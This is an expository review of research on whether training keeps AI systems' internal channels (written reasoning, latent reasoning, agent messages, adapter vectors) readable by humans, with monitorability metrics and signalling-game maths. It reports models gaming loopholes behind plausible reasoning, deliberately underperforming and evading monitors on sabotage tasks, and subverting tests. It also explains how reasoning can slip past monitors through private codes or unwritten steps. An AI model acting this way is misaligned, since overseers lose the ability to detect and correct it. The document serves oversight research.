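# Which training pressures keep learned internal interfaces readable by humans

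## What is a learned internal interface, and when is it readable?

A learned internal interface is a channel inside a trained AI system through which one part of the system, or one step of its work, passes information to another. An engineer decides that the channel exists and how wide it is, but nobody defines what its signals mean. The sending and receiving parts develop a code during training, as they adjust to each other until the whole system does well at its task. Sometimes the code is plain English, and sometimes it is a list of four thousand numbers. The difference matters to anyone overseeing the system, because these channels carry much of what an overseer would like to know, such as which evidence went into an answer or whether the system took a shortcut.

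### Tokens, layers, activations and weights

Most of the systems in question are language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. In each transformer layer, an attention step lets each position draw in information from earlier positions, and a small network then updates each position's vector separately.

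A model's activations are the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Its weights are the numbers inside each layer that determine how the layer transforms its input. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The system appends that token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

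### Four kinds of interface

An adapter is a small trained component added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built adapters that let language models handle pictures. An image encoder turned each patch of a picture into a vector, and the adapter, a three-layer network, converted that vector into one the language model could take in alongside its word vectors. These converted vectors are the interface. Training adjusted only the adapter, so that the language model would give the right caption a higher probability. This objective did not require the vectors to resemble words.

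When several AI agents share a job, the interface is the messages they send each other. One agent might search a codebase and send another a note saying that the bug is in the date parser. If the two agents exchanged raw activations instead, a person watching would see only numbers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) treats these as very different systems, because only text messages put a readable step between one agent's computation and the next.

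Written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text a model writes for itself before it answers. A model asked for 17 × 24 may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) describes this text as a scratch pad whose contents go back through all the model's layers to produce the next step. This channel connects earlier and later steps of a single model's work.

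In latent reasoning, a model still feeds the result of each step into the next, but as a vector instead of words. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that Coconut, a method from Meta, takes the last vector of a forward pass and uses it directly as the next input, without choosing a token. If the model works out 340 and 68 along the way, those numbers are encoded somewhere in a vector.

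### The training signals

Almost every language model first learns to imitate human text. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of this text and adjusts the model's weights to make the token a person wrote next more probable. A model that used "therefore" or "seven" differently from people would predict their writing badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that pretraining therefore leaves a human-language prior, a learned tendency to use words as people do, and that this prior is the key reason people can read a chain of thought.

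Later stages add rewards. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. A checker compares the answer with 408, or runs the program against its tests, and ignores whatever the model wrote along the way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such training shapes written reasoning much as it shapes activations, only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Process supervision scores the intermediate steps themselves, perhaps for valid logic or a certain style.

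Developers often combine these with penalties. A length penalty charges for each token of reasoning, so a model that skips steps and still gets the answer right comes out ahead. A KL penalty charges for departing from a reference model, usually a copy saved before the reward training began. In its common form, training maximises

reward − β · KL,

where KL is the average of log(p/q) over the tokens the model produces, p is the probability the current model gives a token, and q is the probability the reference model gives it. A token with p = 0.8 and q = 0.1 contributes ln 8, about 2.1, and β sets the price per unit. The formula contains only the probabilities of words. A model could keep every word about as likely as before and still come to rely on some of them as signals for something else.

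### Legible, complete, monitorable

"Readable" can refer to several properties, and an interface can have some without the others. Legibility is the degree to which a human, or a model standing in for one, can understand what an interface carries. Coverage is the share of the information behind a decision that passes through the interface. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately, and a toy case in *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why.

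The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a fixed formula gives each term from all the earlier ones. A program that computes them one at a time, and can read only its own written output, writes exactly that list. If the program adds 10 to every number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it, the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Coverage has not changed, because the list still contains everything the program needs, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value gets every one of them wrong. If the program instead computes two terms per step and writes only the second, the list becomes 1, 5, 42. Each number means what it appears to mean, but half of the results are missing.

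The same split occurs in prose. Suppose an exam question comes with a leaked answer key in the margin. One model might write a page of clear chemistry and choose option C without mentioning that it took C from the key. Its explanation is easy to read but omits what drove the decision. Another model might write a few cryptic abbreviations that record the key, the check against the key and the choice. That trace is complete, but only readable to someone who can decode it.

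Coverage in this sense is hard to observe because it refers to what actually drove the decision. As a workable substitute, Emmons and colleagues ask whether a reader could reach the same answer from the written steps. The lucid chemistry reasoning could pass that test. Because a trace on an easy task may be a rationalisation after the fact, Emmons and colleagues apply the test only to tasks hard enough that the model needs its written steps.

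Legibility also depends on the reader's tools. Krojer and colleagues tried three ways of interpreting the same picture vectors. When they looked up the nearest vocabulary words, 32% of the vectors made sense as descriptions of the image. Another standard method, which converts each vector into the output words it makes most likely, gave 24%. Comparing the vectors with those of words inside full sentences gave 68%.

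A reading can also be clear but wrong. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts, which are short strings of vectors that steer a frozen model towards a task. The prompts learned tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, while an extra training term pulled their vectors towards unrelated text. On four of five tasks, the words nearest to the vectors matched the unrelated text with an overlap score of at least 94%, and accuracy fell by about 2% or less. The experiment shows that a fluent translation is weak evidence about what a vector does, but because the mismatch was deliberate, it doesn't show how often nearest-word readings mislead by accident.

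Overseers ultimately want monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines this as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and stresses that it depends on the monitor as well as the agent. A monitor that knows the add-10 rule can easily read the shifted Catalan numbers. Monitorability also depends on the question being asked. A trace that leaves out nearly everything can still show that a model cheated if one of the remaining lines is "Let's hack", a phrase that Korbak and colleagues report from real traces.

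### Why a transformer has to write things down

Levy and colleagues compare the model's situation to being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You could solve quite hard problems this way, but only by writing intermediate results on the board.

The ten seconds correspond to a forward pass. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never back down. A model with 60 layers can therefore carry out only a limited chain of steps that each depend on the previous result, though it can do a vast amount in parallel. Models store activations from earlier tokens to save time, but a standard transformer could recompute all of these from the text. To continue a chain beyond the top layer, the model has to emit a token,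 which then enters at the bottom layer.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a logic circuit with T gates can compute. Each step evaluates one gate and writes down the result, which resets that result's depth to zero. Without written steps, the same transformer cannot solve certain serial problems for inputs of arbitrary length, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory.

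Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on one of these problems, which is like tracking where a cup ends up after a long series of reshuffles of five cups in a row. Transformers that had to answer directly mostly scored around 20%, the same as guessing among the five positions. Transformers that wrote out the arrangement after each reshuffle solved the task. Supplying the same arrangements as training targets, without letting the model read its own results back in, did not fix the failure, so the gain came from writing out the arrangements and reading them back rather than from having more to learn from in training.

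The amount of text a model writes also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers gain little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but gain real capacity for serial computation if it grows in proportion to the input length. For a 1,000-token input, these correspond to roughly ten steps and a thousand steps.

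Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the argument into a measurement called opaque serial depth, which is the longest path through a computation's elementary operations that does not pass through a point people can interpret. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows as L(log T + log D). Writing more reasoning barely raises it, because each token starts a new path. They calculated upper bounds by hand of 4,490 operations for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 11,662 for the 27B version. Latent reasoning removes the interpretable points between steps, so the bound is multiplied by the number of latent steps. A thousand latent steps in the 27B model would raise it to about 12 million operations.

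The depth measurement depends on what counts as a point people can interpret. For example, DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and refines them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the channel between passes is unreadable, and at 1.1 times if it is readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a channel as interpretable if pretraining on human-understandable material gave its tokens their meanings, and if the developers have neither added new kinds of output nor repurposed the old ones. Ordinary reward training doesn't disqualify it, even if the text turns to gibberish. Their measure therefore shows that the architecture forces long reasoning to pass through words, but whether people can still understand those words depends on training.

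The argument also applies only to standard transformers. A looped transformer sends activations through the same block of layers several times before producing a token, which adds depth without adding text. Kahn reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used loops in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra's depth could still be two or three times that of the OpenAI models just before it.

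### Needing to think out loud, and tending to

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The first is necessity, where the task takes more serial steps than the model can perform in one forward pass, so it fails unless it writes. The second is propensity, where the model could manage without writing but writes anyway out of habit. A long, many-stage cyberattack plausibly requires written reasoning. Noticing a leaked answer key and copying it does not, so a model that mentions the key does so out of propensity.

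How much a clean trace should reassure us depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning by propensity or by necessity. Propensity is a habit that training instilled and that further training can remove. Necessity is more robust because it rests on the architecture, but it implies only that some information the model uses passes through the text. The text may still be illegible, and the incriminating part of a plan may be short enough to fit inside the activations while the model writes out the laborious, innocent part. The set of tasks that require writing also shrinks as models manage more within a single forward pass.

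OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. On those tasks, only a model's propensity to write out its reasoning made that reasoning visible.

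## How is readability measured?

A developer needs a score to show that one model is less monitorable than another. Several are in use, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same channel. The oldest come from experiments on messages between agents, where researchers wanted to know whether the messages were still English.

### Messages

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tried several measures on the same messages in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. The messages came from a game in which a speaker agent described one of two cartoon scenes and a listener agent had to identify which one it was.

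The simplest measure is likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities that a separate language model, trained on human text, assigns to the words in a message. One speaker, trained on game reward without any constraint to keep its messages in English, produced strings like "it is camping camping camping" and averaged −442, while an ordinary captioning model averaged about −9. Likelihood can detect this kind of collapse without any human reference, but it doesn't measure whether a message matches its subject. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) illustrates the problem with an agent that should convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" but sends "democracy is a political system", which is good English.

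A milder version occurred in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where one agent translated French into English and another translated that English into German. When the researchers rewarded the first agent for likely English, its messages scored slightly better on likelihood than those of an agent that also had to match a picture of the scene. But they were further from the human translation and contained far too many quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions.

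Lee and colleagues measured the distance from the human translation with BLEU, a score that counts the short word sequences a text shares with human references. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives the example of a sentence with 18 words and punctuation marks. Of these, 15 also appear in the references, as do 10 of the sentence's 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, about 0.42, and lowers it if the text is shorter than the reference.

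BLEU counts only local word sequences, so the sentence's eight matching chunks can go in any order. That gives at least 40,320 versions with roughly the same score, including one that begins "which will he was". BLEU also gives no credit for correct paraphrases, such as "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott". This makes it hard to use for studying drift, because it doesn't separate wrong words from synonyms. One of Lee and colleagues' models used "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference had "child", and BLEU penalizes "punk" no more than it would "kid". Reiter (2018) examined 284 correlations from 34 papers in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* and concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to diagnose translation systems, but not to judge individual texts or anything outside translation. Scoring the French-to-German game is close to the supported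 use, but scoring notes passed between coding agents would not be.

The most direct test is to give the messages to people. In the picture game, a speaker trained on reward alone succeeded 98% of the time with its training partner but only 50% of the time with human listeners, no better than guessing. Lazaridou and colleagues then tested a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent, true and identical to a human reference. When training adjusted only the component that chose the caption, people succeeded 92% of the time and the partner 88%. When training also adjusted how both agents processed images, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, but the partner still picked the right one because the pair had settled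 on some extra meaning for the phrase. Measures of likelihood and word overlap cannot detect such private conventions.

Human listeners are expensive, though, and their success depends on the task. Given a randomly chosen human caption, people picked the right one of two pictures 92% of the time when the pictures were easy to tell apart and 81% when they were similar. People can pick correctly from one clue, so a high score doesn't show that they understood the whole message. The automatic measures are only a partial substitute. Lazaridou and colleagues checked nine speakers and found that likelihood significantly predicted which messages people would get right for four of them, and single-word overlap did so for six.

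### Vectors

A person can't read a vector at all without some translation into words. The simplest is the nearest vocabulary word. A language model stores one vector for each token, and the method compares the unknown vector h with each stored vector e by cosine similarity,

cos(h, e) = h·e / (|h| |e|),

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The tokens with the highest similarity serve as the reading.

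This procedure returns words for any vector, even a random one, so someone has to judge whether the words fit. Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5, which saw the image patch and the top five words and counted the vector as interpretable if any of them matched. Its verdicts agreed substantially with human ones, but accepting any of five words is a lenient standard. The result also depends heavily on the language model. With nearest-word lookup, 34–62% of picture vectors counted as interpretable in systems built on OLMo and under 20% in those built on Qwen2, but when the vectors were compared with words in full sentences, most were interpretable in both. A low score may therefore reflect a poor choice of reference vectors. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that even ordinary words have odd neighbours in this space, mainly spelling variants and unrelated tokens such as the name of a textbook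 website.

Nearest-word lookup also loses information. Many different vectors share the same nearest word, but the model computes with the exact vector, so the lost detail can still affect its behaviour. This is how the soft prompts of Khashabi and colleagues could solve one task while their nearest words described another, which worked better in larger models. The method that converts vectors into likely output words is ambiguous in a different way. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that this method cannot separate meaning already in the adapter's vector from meaning the language model added.

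With a trained probe, a researcher looks for one property at a time. Suppose the property is whether a photograph was taken indoors. The researcher collects vectors with known labels and fits a small classifier, in the simplest case

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result into a probability. If the classifier does well on new vectors, they contain the information, whether or not any vocabulary word lies nearby.

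A probe can recover information that the system doesn't use. For example, it might recover the lighting with 95% accuracy from the vectors received by a model that counts coins in photographs, even though the lighting has no effect on the count. To test whether the model uses this information, the researcher has to change the vector along the direction w and see whether the count changes. A powerful probe may also compute something that the system never did. If the vectors contain two numbers, the probe may learn to add them and output the sum. Failure is hard to interpret too, because the information might be present in a form that this type of probe can't extract.

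### Written reasoning

A grader can assess text directly, without translating it first. Emmons and colleagues have a language model grade each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage. The five reasoning models they tested averaged at least 95% of the maximum on both, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

Reasoning can also get high grades while becoming harder to monitor. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with a built-in loophole, and in some runs added a reward for reasoning that a monitor judged honest. On maths problems, this reward raised average coverage from 2.1 to 3.3, and legibility was close to 4 with or without it. But the monitor became worse at spotting cheating, because the models wrote out plausible working and then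 gave an answer that exploited the loophole.

Checking a monitor's predictions is safer, but it requires knowing what the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's definition of monitorability, uses three kinds of test to determine this.

An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt. If the model's behaviour changes too, the monitor should find the reason in the text. Suppose researchers add a hint to a four-option question, and the model picks the hinted option 85% of the time, compared with 25% by chance without the hint. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the hinted answers, but nobody can tell which individual answers it caused. A monitor therefore gets full marks for detection if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. This threshold is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time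 and otherwise guesses, the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers it caused and still get full marks.

Process tests use problems with only a few known solution methods. Experts list the methods, and the monitor looks for one of them in the reasoning behind each correct answer. For a question about the speed of a muon, the experts accepted an argument from the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, or time dilation combined with hyperbolic identities. A model that found a new method would count as unmonitorable.

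In an outcome-property test, the result is enough to tell what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor has to find evidence of that. Labels based on results are less clear for sabotage. Monitors often flagged models that had attempted sabotage and failed, and those flags looked like false alarms under the original labels.

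Guan and colleagues score the monitor's predictions with g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

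The reason for using g-mean² is that models misbehave at different rates. The F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, and that share depends on how common cheating is. For example, if a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheats and 99% of honest answers, its F1 is 0.99 when half the answers are cheats. When only 1% are cheats, half of its flags are false alarms and its F1 drops to about 0.66. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. G-mean² is therefore better for comparing models, but an overseer can't use it alone to predict how many false alarms to expect in practice.

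Small samples can distort the score too. During one OpenAI training run, monitorability appeared to fall on a test of deliberate underperformance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan and colleagues traced the fall to noise. The model had largely stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor lost points for failing to explain ordinary mistakes. They now use part of the samples to check that an intervention had a real effect and the rest to compute the score. Late in the run, too few problems passed this check to report a score.

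### How much can reading the reasoning help?

The scores above describe particular monitors. Anwar and colleagues ask what the best possible monitor could gain. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning and Y the property of interest, such as whether the final code cheats. The gain δ is the accuracy of the best guess about Y from X and Z together, minus the accuracy of the best guess from X alone. They prove that

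0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X)).

I(Y;Z|X) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. It is measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 0.02 nats, reading Z can raise accuracy by at most √0.04 = 0.2, so if the best possible accuracy from the prompt alone is 60%, adding the reasoning can't raise it above 80%.

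The proof starts from the probabilities a perfect reader would assign to each value of Y. Reading Z shifts these probabilities, and the chance that the reader's best guess is correct can rise by no more than the total size of the shifts. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that total to √(2 · KL), where KL measures how far the probabilities after reading diverge from those before. Averaging over prompts and traces turns the KL term into the mutual information. The bound is loose because any probability one answer gains must come from the others, so half the total shift would also be a valid limit, which gives 0.1 in the example. From 0.5 nats upwards, the published bound is at least 1, so it doesn't exclude any possible improvement.

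It follows that reasoning has to be informative for monitoring to gain anything from it. But informative reasoning may be about the wrong thing. Writing O for the model's final output, Anwar and colleagues split the information as

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

Suppose a trace reveals which sorting algorithm a program will use, and cheating programs use each algorithm as often as honest ones do. The trace then contains a lot of information about the output but none about cheating. All the information is in the last term, and δ is zero.

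Real monitors are less accurate than the best possible one for two reasons. The *information gap* is the error that arises when the monitor can't interpret the text well enough to predict what the model will do, for example because the text uses a private shorthand. *Elicitation error* arises when the monitor misjudges the property it is checking for, even if the output is clear. For example, it may correctly predict that the model will hard-code the answers to two visible tests but not classify that as cheating. Anwar and colleagues measure both errors as KL terms and show that the loss of accuracy is at most √(2 × their sum).

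The information gap and elicitation error have different remedies. Training the monitor on samples from the model can narrow the information gap, and using the model itself as the monitor removes it by construction. A more capable monitor, more reasoning time or a clearer question can reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, since current models have little ability to hide reasoning in coded text. None of these remedies recovers information that the model never wrote down, but sometimes that doesn't matter. Guan and colleagues note that a model can skip writing 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without confusing a monitor that can do that step itself.

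### Comparing scores across settings

These measures do not share a scale. A score of 0.5 is what random guessing gets in the two-picture game, but it is twice what random guessing gets in g-mean², and its meaning in BLEU depends on the references. The percentages that Krojer and colleagues report depend on their judge and its five guesses. The way g-mean² is applied also varies between tests. Process tests have no clear negative cases, so Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1, and the score then measures only detection. Intervention tests use the more lenient detection standard. Guan and colleagues also drop tests with too few usable cases, and they warn that averages in different plots may therefore not be comparable.

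It is sounder to compare changes in readability within each setting, where the task, the reader and the measure stay fixed and only the training signal varies. Numbers from different settings can't show, for example, that agents' messages are twice as readable as an adapter's vectors.

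## Why would training move an interface away from human language?

A reward for success depends only on whether a message works, and a message can work without having its usual English meaning. The philosopher David Lewis described the underlying problem in 1969 with the signalling game. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act, and both win if the act fits the state. AI researchers study communication between agents with picture games, which *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces back to Lewis.

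### Twenty-four codes that work equally well

Suppose one agent has found a bug in one of four files, which contain the parser, the database, the network code and the display. It can send a second agent one of the words "parser", "database", "network" or "display". The second agent then opens one file, and both earn a reward of 1 if the bug is there. A code succeeds every time if the first agent uses a different word for each file and the second agent maps each word back to the right file. There are 4! = 24 such codes. One of them is English, and in nine of the others no word has its English meaning.

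All 24 codes earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour English. Each code is also stable. If the first agent starts writing "network" for parser bugs while the second still opens the network code, both lose reward. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, note that a game with n signals has n! perfect codes, and that in a standard model of evolution a population close to any of them moves back to it. This stability helps keep the agents using English if they start with it, but it equally helps keep them using any other code they reach.

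Something outside the reward therefore has to select the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that, for Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it persists because nobody gains by departing from it alone. People can settle on a convention because one option stands out. Cochran and Barrett (2021), in *How signaling conventions are established*, give the example of "hiccup", which sounds a little like a hiccup. Language models have a much stronger pull towards human language, because pretraining has already taught them how people use words like "parser".

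Agents that start without such a pull settle on a code by luck. In the simplest model, each agent begins by choosing at random, and every success makes the choices behind it more likely next time, so an early lucky guess can become a fixed meaning. Cochran and Barrett report that about 21% of simulated runs with four states, and 59% with eight, get stuck on an imperfect code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that learning can settle permanently on codes in which one word covers several states. If "parser" stands for both parser bugs and database bugs, even a reader who knows the code can't tell which kind was meant.

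The codes also differ between runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by all swerving left or all swerving right, depending on the training run. When robots from separate runs meet, they crash half the time. A person reading an AI system's messages has a similar problem, because they weren't part of the training run that produced the code.

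### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty adds a preference for English. Written out over all possible messages m, reward minus β times KL becomes

Σ π(m) r(m) − β Σ π(m) log(π(m)/π₀(m)),

where r(m) is a message's expected reward, π₀(m) and π(m) are its probabilities under the reference model and the trained model, and the π(m) must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard way to handle such a constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(m) is zero:

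r(m) − β (log(π(m)/π₀(m)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every message, solving for π(m) gives

π(m) = π₀(m) · exp(r(m)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. No other distribution does as well. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows this by rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from this solution, which is zero only at the solution itself. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out, physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution. Here β plays the part of temperature: the lower it is, the more the best-rewarded messages dominate.

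When comparing two messages, Z cancels. For an English message E and a private one P,

π(E)/π(P) = π₀(E)/π₀(P) · exp((r(E) − r(P))/β).

Suppose the reference model gives the English message E a probability of 0.01 and the private message P a probability of 0.000001, and P earns 0.1 more reward. The first factor is then 10,000. At β = 0.05, the second factor is exp(−2), about 0.135, so E is still about 1,350 times as likely as P. At β = 0.01, it is exp(−10), about 0.000045, and P is about twice as likely as E. The two are equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 10,000, or about 0.011. Even at β = 0.05, E may not be more likely than all private messages combined, because about 1,350 messages with the same reward and reference probability as P would together be as likely as E.

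If E and P earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and English keeps its 10,000-fold lead at any positive β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the general rule that the optimum preserves the reference model's proportions among outputs with equal reward. So in principle, even a tiny penalty breaks the tie between the 24 codes.

The penalty is much less effective against private codes made of ordinary sentences. Two agents might use "the parser has a bug" for urgent bugs and "there is a bug in the parser" for the rest. If the reference model finds both sentences equally likely, the first factor is 1. A 0.1 reward advantage for following the code then makes the sentence that fits the code about seven times as likely as the other, even at β = 0.05.

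Replacing the reference model during training also allows more drift, because each replacement makes the drift so far part of the new baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. If training reached the optimum before every replacement, k periods would apply the factor exp(r/β) k times, which is the same as dividing β by k. In the example with β = 0.05, English would be 1,350 times as likely as the private message after the first period and about 180 times as likely after the second. After the fifth, the private message would be more likely than English, just as if β had been 0.01 from the start. R1-Zero trained for 26 such periods. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in 400 steps, and DeepSeek also rescaled its rewards, so the arithmetic only indicates the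 direction of the effect.

### Where training actually ends up

The formula describes the best possible end point, which training may never reach. One obstacle, which favours English, is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own outputs, so it has to produce a private message by chance before any reward can reinforce it. R1-Zero's entire run used about 5.3 million outputs, so an output with a one-in-a-million chance would have come up about five times if its probability had stayed the same.

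This may be part of why reward training tends to stay close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the related finding that such training causes less forgetting to the use of the model's own outputs, more than to the KL penalty. English can therefore survive without an explicit penalty, at least for a while. But a private code can develop gradually. A model can drop an article, then a verb, then half a noun, and each change is likely enough to come up by chance.

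A real network may also be unable to represent the optimal distribution, because reproducing the reference model's full variety of successful outputs is harder than putting nearly all the probability on one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can therefore drive a model towards a few outputs and away from the variety the penalty was meant to preserve. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to reward maximisation itself, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. English still starts with a large advantage, but the tie-breaking rule no longer guarantees that the model will keep using it.

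### What pulls a code away from English

The private message's extra 0.1 of reward could come from its shortness alone. If a developer subtracts 0.01 of reward per token, a two-token message earns 0.1 more than a twelve-token English sentence with the same content. A narrow channel has a similar effect, because a code that packs more into each symbol gets more of the task done. People also shorten what they write. *Convention for One* (2026) describes a forgetful man who comes to write "CER" for cereal in his shopping lists.

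Penalties on messages can even lead training to favor one code over others that would otherwise work equally well. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), separately trained agents could agree on a code because messages were penalized and some meanings came up more often than others. Using the least penalized signals for the most common meanings is an obvious choice that needs no prior agreement, but the resulting code isn't based on English. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a language model was trained to reason in a short sequence of invented tokens. A few tokens came to dominate while many stayed rare, much as words do in human languages, although none of the tokens had a human meaning to begin with. Length penalties put the same pressure on ordinary written reasoning, which starts out in English.

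Training the reader along with the writer removes another protection. Departing from English lowers reward only if the reader still interprets messages as English. When both learn together, each can adjust to small shifts in the other, so the pair can move step by step to a new code with little loss of reward. Lazaridou and colleagues found that training speakers with a fixed listener instead of an adapting one improved communication with people for three of four speaker types and worsened it for the fourth.

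Chain of thought is unusual because the same model writes and reads it. *Convention for One* argues that people play Lewis's game with themselves. In one example, a woman tips over her medicine bottle at night to tell her later self that she has taken her pill. The paper also suggests that such private conventions are generally less stable than shared ones, since only one person has to change. A language model reads and writes with the same weights, so a single update can change both what it means by a word and how it interprets that word.

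Wording can drift at random even when a private code has no advantage. Rewards reinforce every word in a successful output, including words that made no difference. If nothing pulls the wording back, these accidental changes add up. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that a model trained only on whether its answers are correct can move arbitrarily far from human language without its reward ever falling. The proof doesn't show that such drift is likely.

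Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest that whether training moves reasoning away from human language depends on the task. They trained three small models on school maths problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by having the models imitate worked solutions. Other models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, which could solve very few of the problems beforehand, reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. The Qwen model showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning drifts when a model discovers new behaviour.

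Llama and Gemma models trained with reward in separate runs also followed each other's reasoning less well than those trained by imitation in separate runs. This fits the signalling game, where each run can settle on a different code. But the difference may arise partly because the imitation-trained models had all copied the same solutions. The experiment used one dataset and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how much drift to expect in large models.

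Finally, the system may be able to bypass the interface. Suppose the second agent can also read the bug report and finds the right file 95% of the time without any message. A perfect message then adds at most 0.05 to the expected reward, compared with 0.75 if the agent would otherwise have to guess among four files, so training puts little pressure on the message to stay informative. A KL penalty may keep the message legible as fluent English, but its coverage falls because the decision now depends on information that never passes through it.

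### What could keep the code English

Several features of training could counter these forces, and each has a weakness that experiments can look for.

The most direct way to keep an interface readable is to anchor it to human data, either by penalising distance from a reference model or by continuing to mix human text into training. Sullivan and Koller proved that training on imitation alone puts a fixed limit on drift, because a model that stopped giving probability to what people write would match its training data badly. The limit depends on the data and may allow a lot of drift.

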